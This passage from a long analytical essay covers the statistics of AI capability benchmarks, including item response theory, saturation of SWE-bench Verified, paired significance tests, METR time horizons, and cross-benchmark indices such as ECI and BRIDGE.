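The approximation is slightly too high for the widest benchmark, where the exact figure is about 11.2. A wide benchmark therefore separates models less sharply than a narrow one, but does so for longer. METR's results for models from 2024 imply a gain of about 1.4 log-odds a year. At that rate, models would cross the middle range of the narrow benchmark (s = 1) in just under four years and that of the wide one (s = 4) in about eight.

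METR built its suite to cover a wide range of difficulty. The time humans need for its tasks spans nearly 17 doublings. At 0.55 log-odds per doubling, task length alone gives a difficulty range of more than nine log-odds units. SWE-bench Pro has behaved more like a narrow benchmark, since its best score rose from 23% to 80% in eight months, though broken tests and models' familiarity with the answers may have contributed to the rise.

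### What one task adds

Item response theory measures how much a task reveals about a model's ability. For a task with discrimination a and success probability P, the quantity is:

information = a²P(1 − P)

A task gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of success, and doubling the task's discrimination quadruples the information at that point. A benchmark's information is the sum over its tasks, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of that sum. If a model has an even chance on each of a hundred tasks with a discrimination of 1, the benchmark gives 25 units of information and the standard error is 0.2. If the model improves until it succeeds on each task 99% of the time, the information falls to about 1 unit and the standard error becomes five times as large.

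A task provides no information when P is 0 or 1. If every current model solves it, or none does, it adds the same amount to every score and so can't change the order of the models or the gaps between them. An unsolved task may become useful later, when some models can solve it, but a task that every current model solves will only help to measure weaker models.

Unreliable grading also reduces information. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that adds a floor for each task, the chance of passing by luck, and a ceiling, the chance that even a very capable agent passes. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 80% cuts the information from 0.25 to 0.17 units for a task with a discrimination of 1 whose difficulty matches the model's ability.

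### The top of SWE-bench Verified

In September 2026 Liu and colleagues used the published task-by-task results of 134 submissions to measure how many SWE-bench Verified tasks still distinguish between systems. For any group of systems, they count the tasks that at least one system solved and at least one failed, and call this the effective size of the comparison.

| Systems compared | Tasks solved by all | Tasks solved by none | Effective size |
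|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |

Across all 134 submissions, the effective size is 468, so the benchmark appears to discriminate well when the group includes weak systems. Among the top ten, however, two-thirds of the tasks do not help separate one system from another.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the two-parameter formula to the results. The tasks that don't distinguish the top ten have a higher average discrimination (2.52) than the 164 that do (1.82), which seems contradictory.

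The fit covers every submission from 2023 to 2025, so a task can have high discrimination and still be far too easy for all the leaders, as Block's tasks are for very strong models. Suppose a task with a discrimination of 2.52 lies two units below a leading system's ability. The system solves it 99.4% of the time, and the task's information is 0.04. For a task with a discrimination of 1.82 only half a unit below the system's ability, the information is 0.68, about 17 times as much.

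Part of the difference probably comes from how the tasks are sorted. Strong systems almost always pass an easy task with high discrimination, but one of the ten may well fail a task with low discrimination by chance, and that one failure is enough for the task to count as informative. Each submission has only one run, so some of the 164 tasks may separate the top ten only by luck. The number of informative tasks also tends to rise as more systems are compared, because a single odd result can add a task.

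The benchmark as a whole gives the most information about systems slightly below the median. The information falls from 278 for a median system to 118 for one in the top ten, so the standard error of estimated ability rises from 0.060 to 0.092.

The leaders also solve largely the same tasks. In a typical pair of systems that each solve at least 370 tasks, the stronger one solves 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one solves, compared with an expected 77.4% if their successes were unrelated. Two systems tie for the lead with 396 tasks each, and together they solve only 414.

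### Sampling error

Even a benchmark full of informative tasks contains only some of the tasks it might have contained, and a different selection would have produced different scores. If tasks are independent draws from a larger pool and a model succeeds on a share p of them, the standard error of its score is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score | Standard error | Gap needed between two models tested on separate tasks |
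|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |
| GDPval, public tasks | 220 | 50% | 3.4 points | 9.3 points |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 50% | 5.8 points | 16.0 points |

The last column gives the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference between two such scores. The errors printed on the MLE-bench leaderboard mostly reflect variation between runs, which amounts to a point or two. They are enough for comparing agents on those 75 contests, but a comparison of agents on machine-learning competitions in general also has to allow for the choice of contests.

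The formula assumes one pass-or-fail result per task. Averaging several results per task reduces only the part of the error that comes from variation within a task. GDPval's original experiments made nine comparisons per task. If a model's true win rate varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the nine comparisons were otherwise independent, the standard error would be 2.2 points instead of 3.4. The 8.8-point gap between Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 would be just below the threshold with the larger error but well above it with the smaller one.

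Measuring high success rates takes more tasks than the formula might suggest, because it depends on rare failures. An agent that fails one task in a hundred has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row. This is consistent with METR's estimate that measuring a 99% time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

Two models on a benchmark face the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection raises both scores. The difference between them is therefore more precise than the separate errors imply. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the case for comparing language models in this paired way. If the first model alone solves b tasks and the second alone solves c, the standard error of the difference in score is roughly:

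√(b + c)/n

When two models attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one solves and the other fails affect the difference between their scores. Models ranked next to each other in SWE-bench Verified's top thirty typically disagree on 61 tasks, which gives that difference a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If two models scoring 80% were instead tested on separate task sets of the same size, the standard error would be 2.5 points. Using the same tasks for both models therefore improves precision as much as having 2.6 times as many tasks.

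Even so, Liu and colleagues could not separate any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. They used McNemar's test, which checks whether the disagreements favour one system more than chance would explain. With 61 disagreements, one system must lead by about 15 tasks for the difference to be significant, and the typical lead was one. On the original benchmark's 2,294-task test set, where 24 submissions score between 0.2% and 52.6%, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

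Related tasks have the opposite effect and make scores less certain. For families of m tasks whose results have a correlation ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

METR's 228 tasks come in families of about three on average. If results within a family had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of a 50% score would rise from 3.3 to 4.6 points, and the largest families would raise it further. Repeated runs on one task also form a family. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, accounts for this correlation by resampling whole families instead of single results, but many evaluations don't account for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small.

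Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified's tasks come from Django, but McNemar's test treats every task as independent. Accounting for any similarity between tasks from the same project would make the leaders even harder to separate.

### METR's confidence intervals

The bootstrap that METR uses does allow for related tasks, and the resulting intervals are wide. These are the METR estimates from version 1.1 of the suite, in minutes:

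| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The interval for Opus 4.5 spans a factor of 4.3, or about eight months of progress if horizons double every four months. It was wider before METR added more long tasks. Its upper limit was 4.4 times the central estimate on the original suite and is 2.3 times the central estimate on version 1.1.

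Overlapping intervals on METR's plot don't show that two models are tied. METR resamples separately for each model, so each interval includes uncertainty from task selection, and two models share most of that uncertainty. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals are too wide for METR to distinguish models whose abilities obviously differ. This describes the plot fairly but understates what the data can distinguish.

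When METR moved from one platform for running agents, Vivaria, to another, Inspect, it tested five models on both with the same tasks. The horizon of o3 was 94 minutes on Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes on Inspect (39 to 150). Those intervals almost coincide, but a paired test of the success rates found that o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, as did GPT-4o. Two significant results out of five are unlikely to be due to chance alone. A paired interval for the ratio of two models' horizons would therefore be a better guide to which model is ahead than the separate intervals on METR's plot.

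### Tiers instead of ranks

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, applied the same paired test to several benchmarks in November. They went down each ranking and started a new tier whenever an entry was significantly worse than the best entry in the current tier, correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Benchmark | Tasks analysed | Tiers among the top ten |
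|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1 |
| METR's suite | 210 | 3 |
| MLE-bench | 74 | 4 |

MLE-bench has the fewest tasks but the most tiers, so its leading entries must be much further apart than those on SWE-bench Verified, where the top ten are within 3.6 points of each other. The statistical test can detect a gap of about 6.3 points there 80% of the time, but no two of those ten are that far apart. In September 2024, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and fell into three tiers.

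Three tiers may be too many for METR's suite, because the test shuffles results within each task as if the tasks were unrelated, ignoring the families they belong to. Dong and colleagues leave out GDPval because they need a score with a fixed pass mark or a measured quantity, and expert preferences provide neither. GDPval-AA can't reliably order its top three models.

The number of tiers also depends on whether the analysis corrects for multiple comparisons. Liu and colleagues divide SWE-bench Verified's top thirty systems into three tiers without the correction and two with it. Two systems in the same tier need not be equally good, since the test may have too little data to separate them.

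More accurate grading would not reliably settle the order of agents ranked next to each other. Dong and colleagues regraded agents with stronger tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs. This reversed 8 of the 18 adjacent pairs that had different scores, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random. But regrading did shrink the top tier, from 23 of the top 30 agents to five.

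### Separating models from scaffolds

A SWE-bench leaderboard entry combines a model with a particular scaffold, so even a clear gap between two entries may not reflect a difference between the models. Liu and colleagues found entries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in nine scaffolds, where it solved between 168 and 317 tasks. That range of 29.8 percentage points is more than three times the spread of the top thirty entries.

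Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, try to separate the two by giving each model and each scaffold its own ability and adding them:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

If this formula held exactly, a good scaffold would raise every model's log-odds by the same amount, and models would rank the same in any scaffold. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't quite hold. EPAM's scaffold, AI/Run, solved 95 more tasks than the scaffold SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. The smaller lead could be a ceiling effect, since the same gain in log-odds adds fewer points at a high score. But a ceiling can't explain why AI/Run and a third scaffold, Agentless, ranked in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the opposite order with GPT-4o.

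These comparisons come from public submissions, and teams tune their scaffolds to their models, so the comparisons don't isolate the scaffold's effect. To compare models, a tester would have to run all of them in the same scaffold, and ideally in more than one.

### Gaps in the range of difficulty

The score curve also depends on whether the tasks cover the whole range of difficulty. In October 2026 Sun and colleagues published difficulty estimates for the tasks in 25 benchmarks. They rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 for its easiest task to 1 for its hardest, then measured how unevenly the tasks were spread and how large the gaps between them were.

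In ten of the 25 benchmarks, task difficulties differed from an even spread by an average of at least a tenth of the range. Eight benchmarks had a gap in difficulty of at least a tenth of the range. Of the four benchmarks in wide use for agents, only SWE-bench Verified is included, as a 50-task subset called Mini. Its difficulties are fairly evenly spread, with an average deviation of 0.05, but its largest gap is 0.15 and its five largest gaps total 0.47.

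Much of this comes from having only 50 tasks. If 50 difficulties were scattered at random, the largest gap would typically be about 0.09. The estimates are also coarse, because the one-parameter formula gives two tasks the same difficulty if every model attempted both and the same number solved each. Each benchmark has its own scale, so the figures can't show whether one benchmark covers a wider range than another.

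Sun and colleagues prove that a benchmark can miss an improvement that falls within a gap between its tasks' difficulties. Their proof allows success to rise at some difficulties and not others, but under the formula they use to estimate difficulty, a gain in ability raises the chance of success on every task. If Mini's difficulties spanned five units, its largest gap would be about 0.75 units, while the chance of success on a single task takes 4.4 units to climb from 10% to 90%, so the neighbouring tasks would register most of the gain. Gaps matter more when progress is confined to one kind of task, such as those that need a particular skill.

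### What choosing tasks can repair

Testing an agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350–500 on average, according to Ge and colleagues, so evaluators have a practical reason to use fewer tasks. Duan and colleagues estimated full scores from a tenth of the tasks by sorting them into bands by past success rate and taking the most informative ones from each band. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates were off by 4.3 points on average and ranked about 94% of pairs of agents correctly.

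Choosing the most informative tasks regardless of difficulty raised the average error to 19.3 points. These tasks tend to be hard and similar to one another, so as a group they represent the benchmark poorly, even though each one separates agents near its own difficulty well.

The benefit of careful selection is smaller than these figures suggest. Duan and colleagues compare their method with other statistical methods, some of which were off by more than 20 points. The sampling formula gives an average error for 50 randomly picked tasks of about 4.3 points for an agent that scores 80% and 5.4 points for one that scores 50%. An average error of 4.3 points is half the 8.8-point spread of the top thirty. A small subset can therefore place a new agent roughly, but can't rank it among the leaders.

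Selecting which problems to keep can also correct a benchmark with a lopsided mix of difficulties. Sun and colleagues pruned eight mathematics benchmarks to even out this mix, and compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93, while random pruning left it almost unchanged. Most of the improvement came from a few benchmarks that had agreed poorly with the others before pruning.

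Removing tasks from a benchmark adds no information about the leaders. Liu and colleagues rescored SWE-bench Verified's top thirty on the 209 tasks that distinguish the top twenty. The spread between first and thirtieth more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the statistical test still separated none of the 29 neighbouring pairs. The test already excluded tasks on which a pair agreed, so removing them only widened the gaps between scores.

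Adding tasks helps if the new ones separate the systems better than the existing ones do. In one typical pair, the two systems disagree on 54 tasks and one leads by two. Confirming such a small lead would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind. If the disagreements split 60 to 40 in favour of one system, about 900 tasks would be enough. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions to fill gaps in difficulty, and three new questions per benchmark shrank the three largest gaps by a third on average. They tested this on short questions with checkable answers, which are far easier to write than a day-long task with a working grader.

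### Changing the pass mark

Developers usually deal with saturation by moving to a harder benchmark, which interrupts the series of comparable scores. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that accompanied leading models and found that only a third of the agent results in a typical report could be compared with those for the same company's previous model.

An easier option is to keep the tasks and raise the pass mark. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests with numerical scores. They found that a higher pass mark shifted the range of ability over which the benchmark separates models but did not widen it. When a run passed by beating the median human, the top ten models formed a single tier. When the pass mark was the contest winner's score, the best of the newer models split into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored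 zero on every task.

Partial credit does widen it. For a quantity J such as contest performance or the speedup of a program, Dong and colleagues propose:

task score = log(J/baseline)/log(reference/baseline), kept between 0 and 3

A good human result, the reference, scores 1. If the baseline is the original program's speed and an expert makes the program 4 times faster, an agent that makes it 16 times faster scores 2. Under this rule, the newer models on ALE-Bench form three tiers, and no older model scores zero on everything.

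The gain from giving extra credit for results above the human reference depends on how many runs already beat it. On ALE-Bench, nearly half do. On MLE-bench, only 10.8% of runs beat the gold threshold. Grading by Kaggle score instead of medals reduced the number of tiers there from four to three, because a few contests with extreme scores added noise. On METR's suite, 3.7% of runs beat the human reference, so extra credit would hardly help, and METR has to add longer tasks to get past the suite's 16-hour limit.

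## Converting scores on different benchmarks to one scale

Developers keep moving to harder benchmarks, so tracking progress over several years requires comparing scores on different benchmarks. Differences in percentage points are a poor guide for such comparisons.

A rise from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 55%, although both are five percentage points. The first goes from 2.20 to 2.94, and the second from 0 to 0.20. The first also halves the failure rate, while the second cuts it by a tenth.

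Converting scores to log-odds isn't enough to make them comparable, because benchmarks also differ in how much their tasks vary in difficulty. The table below shows two invented benchmarks whose tasks all have a discrimination of 1. Task difficulty is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 on the narrow benchmark and 4 on the wide one.

| Gain in score | Ability needed, narrow benchmark | Ability needed, wide benchmark |
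|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.81 | 1.60 |

The same five points can therefore represent a quarter of a unit of ability or more than one and a half.

### Linking two benchmarks through shared models

To put two benchmarks on one scale, an analyst needs models that have taken both. In this example, models A and B have taken benchmarks X and Y, and model C has taken only Y:

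| Model | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 27% |
| B | 73% | 73% |
| C | – | 88% |

B leads A by 1 in log-odds on X and by 2 on Y. If both benchmarks measure the same ability, a given difference in ability changes the log-odds twice as much on Y as on X. C leads B by 1 on Y, which corresponds to 0.5 on X, so C would score about 82% on X.

If B were the only model with both scores, the analyst could line up the two scales at one point but couldn't compare their units. With two shared models, the analyst can calculate the conversion but has no other shared model to check it against. A lucky result for A on Y would distort every conversion between the benchmarks.

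### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, applies this idea to dozens of benchmarks at once. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter item response formula applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single task. The slope accounts for the difference between wide and narrow benchmarks. For the two invented benchmarks above, the slopes would be about 0.37 and 0.85, even though their individual tasks discriminate equally well.

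The original method fitted capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the reported scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, reports that by August 2026 it had about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, but the typical model had results on only a minority of the benchmarks. Lewis reran Epoch's code and found that slopes were about 1.5 times as steep on average for benchmarks released since the start of 2024 as for older ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty.

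The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. An early version gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.7 and the current one gives it 150, because Epoch changed the scale. These are some of the scores that Epoch AI has published:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6 to 147.3 |
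| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |

Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so the 2.4-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 equals about two months of progress. Their intervals overlap but, as on METR's plot, that doesn't settle whether o3 is better. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) has since given the index better-justified intervals and a way to compare two models directly.

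Index points can also be converted into human time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the four months usually quoted for METR's plot. The five-point rule itself comes from METR's horizons, so this agreement is not independent confirmation.

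METR now has its own capability index, MCI. Kinniment and colleagues included it in the November 2026 update and explain how they model it in a separate appendix from the one on the time horizon. An index like this can rank models by which tasks they solve even if nobody knows how long the tasks take people, which is useful when the longest tasks are too expensive to time. But one number can't show that models did much worse on the update's tests of judgement than on code. Points on MCI and ECI also aren't interchangeable unless someone links the two scales.

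### BRIDGE: from difficulty to minutes

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimate the difficulty of individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and then convert it into human time. They fit the two-parameter formula to a table of successes and failures from five sources:

| Source | Tasks | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original suite | 170 | Success in at least half the runs |
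| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | All hidden tests pass |
| MLE-bench | 38 contests, each treated as three tasks | A valid submission, an above-median score or any medal |
| GDPval | Professional assignments | Gemini 3 Pro's verdict |
| Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contests | Those that at least one model solved | The exact hidden answer |

About half the cells in the table (51%) have a result. Only METR's tasks have the human times used for the conversion, so the researchers fit a straight line to those tasks:

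log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line explains 81% of the variation in log time (R² = 0.81), and each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26. A task three units harder than a typical one-hour task should therefore take a person about 11.5 hours. The same line then predicts times for the tasks from the other sources.

Even with an R² of 0.81, predictions for single tasks are rough, because the times on METR's suite span nearly 17 doublings. If the times were spread evenly over that range, the remaining 19% of the variance would mean a typical error of about two doublings, or a factor of four. Some of that error comes from the human times themselves. Errors may average out over a large set of tasks.

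Cybench can test BRIDGE on tasks outside its calibration, because the contests recorded how long the first human team took to solve each task. BRIDGE's predictions were within a factor of two for 92.3% of the tasks but explained only 45% of the variation in human time. The 45% may be low because the recorded times are close together. If the errors are roughly normal on a log scale, guessing the average time for every task would have been within a factor of two for about 80% of them. One or two badly wrong predictions could also explain the 45%. The test leaves out tasks that no model solved, and their times would be the hardest to predict.

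On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's predicted times rise from one time band to the next and roughly match the labels. This match is surprising because METR timed people new to the code, while the labels are for engineers who know it. If BRIDGE's minutes mean the same as METR's, its predictions should be longer than the labels.

They could match if models find SWE-bench repairs easier than METR tasks that take people equally long. The longer horizons from rescaling the labels also suggest this. If so, two errors in opposite directions produced the agreement. Models might find the repairs easier partly because they were trained on public repairs.

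BRIDGE did better than the simpler methods that Liu, Gala and colleagues tried. Calculating difficulty from raw success rates made tasks look much too short. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro estimated task times from the task descriptions, their estimates covered too narrow a range on SWE-bench Verified and were too high on Cybench.

BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first, with a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, whereas METR estimated nearly five hours for the same model on its original suite. In BRIDGE, the horizon doubles about every six months. This is only partly independent support for METR's exponential trend, since BRIDGE's data include METR's runs and BRIDGE uses METR's human times to convert difficulty into minutes. Liu, Gala and colleagues nevertheless regard the support as independent.

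Success falls more steeply with predicted human time on METR's suite and SWE-bench Verified than on MLE-bench and GDPval, where tasks have lower discriminations.

### One ability or several

ECI and BRIDGE both give each model one ability score to cover all kinds of work. Lewis accepts that this works fairly well, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. But the mix of benchmarks can still affect which model ranks higher.

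For example, suppose one model is two units better than another at code and one unit worse at office documents. If all benchmarks are weighted equally, the first model leads by an average of 1.25 units on three coding benchmarks and one document benchmark, but trails by 0.25 on one coding benchmark and three document benchmarks. Both averages are correct for their mix of tasks.

Some choices about the mix of benchmarks are hard to avoid. Lewis understands that ECI leaves out vision benchmarks when it scores a model that can't process images. The score then reflects the model's other skills fairly, but a user whose work involves reading diagrams would prefer one that counted the missing skill. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, instead audits benchmarks question by question to find which capabilities they measure.

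### Too few models in common

To see whether missing results matter, Liu, Gala and colleagues deleted some of their data at random and fitted the formula again:

| Results deleted | Correlation with original difficulties | Correlation with original abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| 70% | 0.942 | 0.980 |

These numbers support the order of tasks and models more strongly than the distances between them, because they are rank correlations. A rank correlation would stay at 1 even if the new fit stretched one end of the scale to twice its length, which would matter a great deal for converting difficulty into minutes.

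Random deletion is also a milder test than the gaps in real data, because it removes scores evenly across models and leaves many links between benchmarks. In practice, evaluators rarely run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. Epoch's staff have said that they prioritize testing leading models, which leaves coverage of smaller ones patchier. Only a few models may then connect two generations of benchmarks, and an unusual result from one of them would shift the estimates for all the models and benchmarks on the other side of the link.

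### Scaffolds, budgets and graders

An index with one ability score per model also assumes that each model had a similar scaffold and budget on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in its best and worst scaffolds differ by 1.2 in log-odds. On MLE-bench, giving AIRA2 eight GPUs instead of one raised its log-odds of winning a medal by about 0.7.

Liu, Gala and colleagues removed one source of variation by running SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and GDPval in a single scaffold, with a limit of 1,000 turns per task. But they also added results from the public SWE-bench leaderboard, whose entrants used their own scaffolds, and METR's data come from METR's scaffolds. If a model's leaderboard entries used unusually good scaffolds, this may inflate the model's estimated ability.

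Scaffolds also change over time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds of Anthropic and OpenAI, and criticizes METR for not testing them. METR did test them in a side study in February 2026, which is listed in its *Notes*. If much of the improvement did come from scaffolds, an index that credits all progress to models overstates how much the models improved.

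When a defective SWE-bench test rejects correct repairs, the task looks harder than it is, and BRIDGE converts the added difficulty into human time. If the defect adds three units of difficulty, a 20-minute repair is estimated to take nearly four hours. Leaked answers, by contrast, make long tasks look short.

ECI works with whole benchmarks, so the highest score a model can reach matters. On a benchmark where only 84% of the tasks are sound and no model passes the rest, a score of 80% has log-odds of 1.4. That score is 95% of the attainable maximum, which has log-odds of 3.0. Epoch can adjust the formula for such ceilings, and for scores that a model could reach by guessing, but only if it knows what they are. A benchmark also needs a new difficulty and slope when its scaffold or grader changes. Otherwise, the difference between Epoch's own SWE-bench scores from before and after its February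 2026 upgrade would look like progress.

### Models that change places

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models available at the start of 2026. BRIDGE ranked Opus 4.5 ahead, while ECI put Gemini 3 Pro first. Liu, Gala and colleagues suspect that the rankings differ because the two scales use different mixes of benchmarks. BRIDGE consists mostly of long tasks for agents, while ECI also includes mathematics tests such as FrontierMath.

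The settings also differ, so the reversal isn't clear evidence about the two models' relative strengths. Gemini 3 Pro judged BRIDGE's GDPval tasks, but a preference for its own work wouldn't explain why it came second. Chance may also have contributed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is as wide as about six months of progress, and the two models came out in the same month.

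The set-up can produce a large reversal, as it did for an older pair of models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 by 8.8 points on GDPval, but GPT-5 was ahead on METR's suite. Lewis notes that Opus 4.5 more than doubled the time horizon of Opus 4.1, which puts Opus 4.1 below 150 minutes. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 on version 1.1 was 214 minutes, and its later correction can't have lowered it much below 170.

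However, the two models ran in different software on GDPval, and telling GPT-5 to check its formatting raised its win rate by more than half the gap between the models. Claude might still have won if both models had been set up with equal care, but the published scores exaggerate how differently the two benchmarks rank them.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

People who use these scales usually want to know more than which model is better, such as whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and considers this consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures.

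Such comparisons need an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which one unit is the same amount everywhere. Lewis argues that AI capability has no such scale. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that he is 50% better. A test related to an ability is enough to rank models, but to measure how far apart they are, its scores must rise in exact proportion to the ability.

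Lewis first criticizes ECI's use of the logistic function. If three models released a year apart score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark, their progress is steady on the logistic scale, at one unit a year, but slows under a straight-line conversion, from 23 points in the first year to 15 in the second. Lewis points out that when Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with limits at 0 and 100%, it fitted their data about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.86 to 0.87 for both).

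He considers this a fairly minor problem, because the trend would keep its broad shape. He is more concerned that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, just as developers began to train reasoning models. If the mix of tests shifted towards what the new models did best, the index would show an acceleration even if general ability had grown at a constant rate.

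ECI's formula can distinguish better models from steeper benchmarks only under the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data show the order of the models but not how far apart they are.

Lewis suspects a similar effect in METR's horizons. The very short SWAA tasks are roughly the easiest quarter of the suite, and the trend steepens at about the point where models move on from them to HCAST. If HCAST tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration at that point. METR's horizons and ECI would then share a distortion, so neither would confirm the other.

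He rightly calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may really have steeper slopes, in which case the formula would account for them correctly and the acceleration would be real. WeirdML, the only one of Epoch's four measures that showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a low slope, which fits Lewis's explanation but is only one case.

The choice of scale can also affect estimates of acceleration. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. This ratio stays the same if the index has a different zero or unit, but it can change if the scale is stretched at one end. Readers can do little to check such a claim because METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found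 most informative.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes comparing developers by how well their models predict text rather than by task scores. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, its logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. These figures measure prediction exactly, but the post stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. An equal fall in perplexity therefore needn't mean an equal gain in what a model can do.

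Human time offers a better but limited answer to Lewis. Minutes have a true zero and equal intervals. If the tasks that the best agents complete with a 50% success rate double in length in four months, that doubling is a fact about the tasks and the people timed on them, whatever capability may be. It doesn't mean that the agents are twice as capable. Lewis shows that reading it that way would be odd, because METR's horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, and one new version would count as a bigger advance than all previous progress combined.

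Lewis would take the logarithm of human time. He suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the task's difficulty minus the person's ability. If so, a less able person takes longer than a more able one by the same factor on every task, and METR's doubling time would be the same whichever people it had timed.

In practice, the multiple isn't constant. The gap between METR's contractors and its maintainers varied widely from job to job, so timing different people could also change the trend. The choice of tasks matters too, and METR accepted that version 1.1 of its suite slightly changed what it was estimating. Doubling the length of task a system can complete doesn't always take the same improvement, since 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks. If an index is converted into minutes, the fitted line also may not hold beyond the longest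 tasks that anyone has timed.

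## Whether the scores predict success at real work

An employer can check a score given in hours of human work by assigning agents jobs that take staff two or eight hours and counting how many they finish. OpenAI and Google have published such counts from their own companies. At OpenAI, success falls with task length about as gradually as on METR's suite, but it starts from a much lower level. That difference comes partly from the tasks and partly from differences in how METR and OpenAI count human hours.

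### How benchmark tasks differ from jobs

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate jobs. The eight hours refer to how long the tasks take someone new to the work. The tasks are nearly all software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and have goals that a program can't score. GDPval covers far more occupations but also leaves out work that requires talking to other people.

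Witkin thinks these admissions undermine METR's headline result. He quotes the original paper's list of ways its tasks differ from real work: no other agents to work with or compete against, few scarce resources, few single mistakes that cause failure, and an environment that changes only when the agent acts. No model in that study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the main finding, because messy tasks are closest to real engineering.

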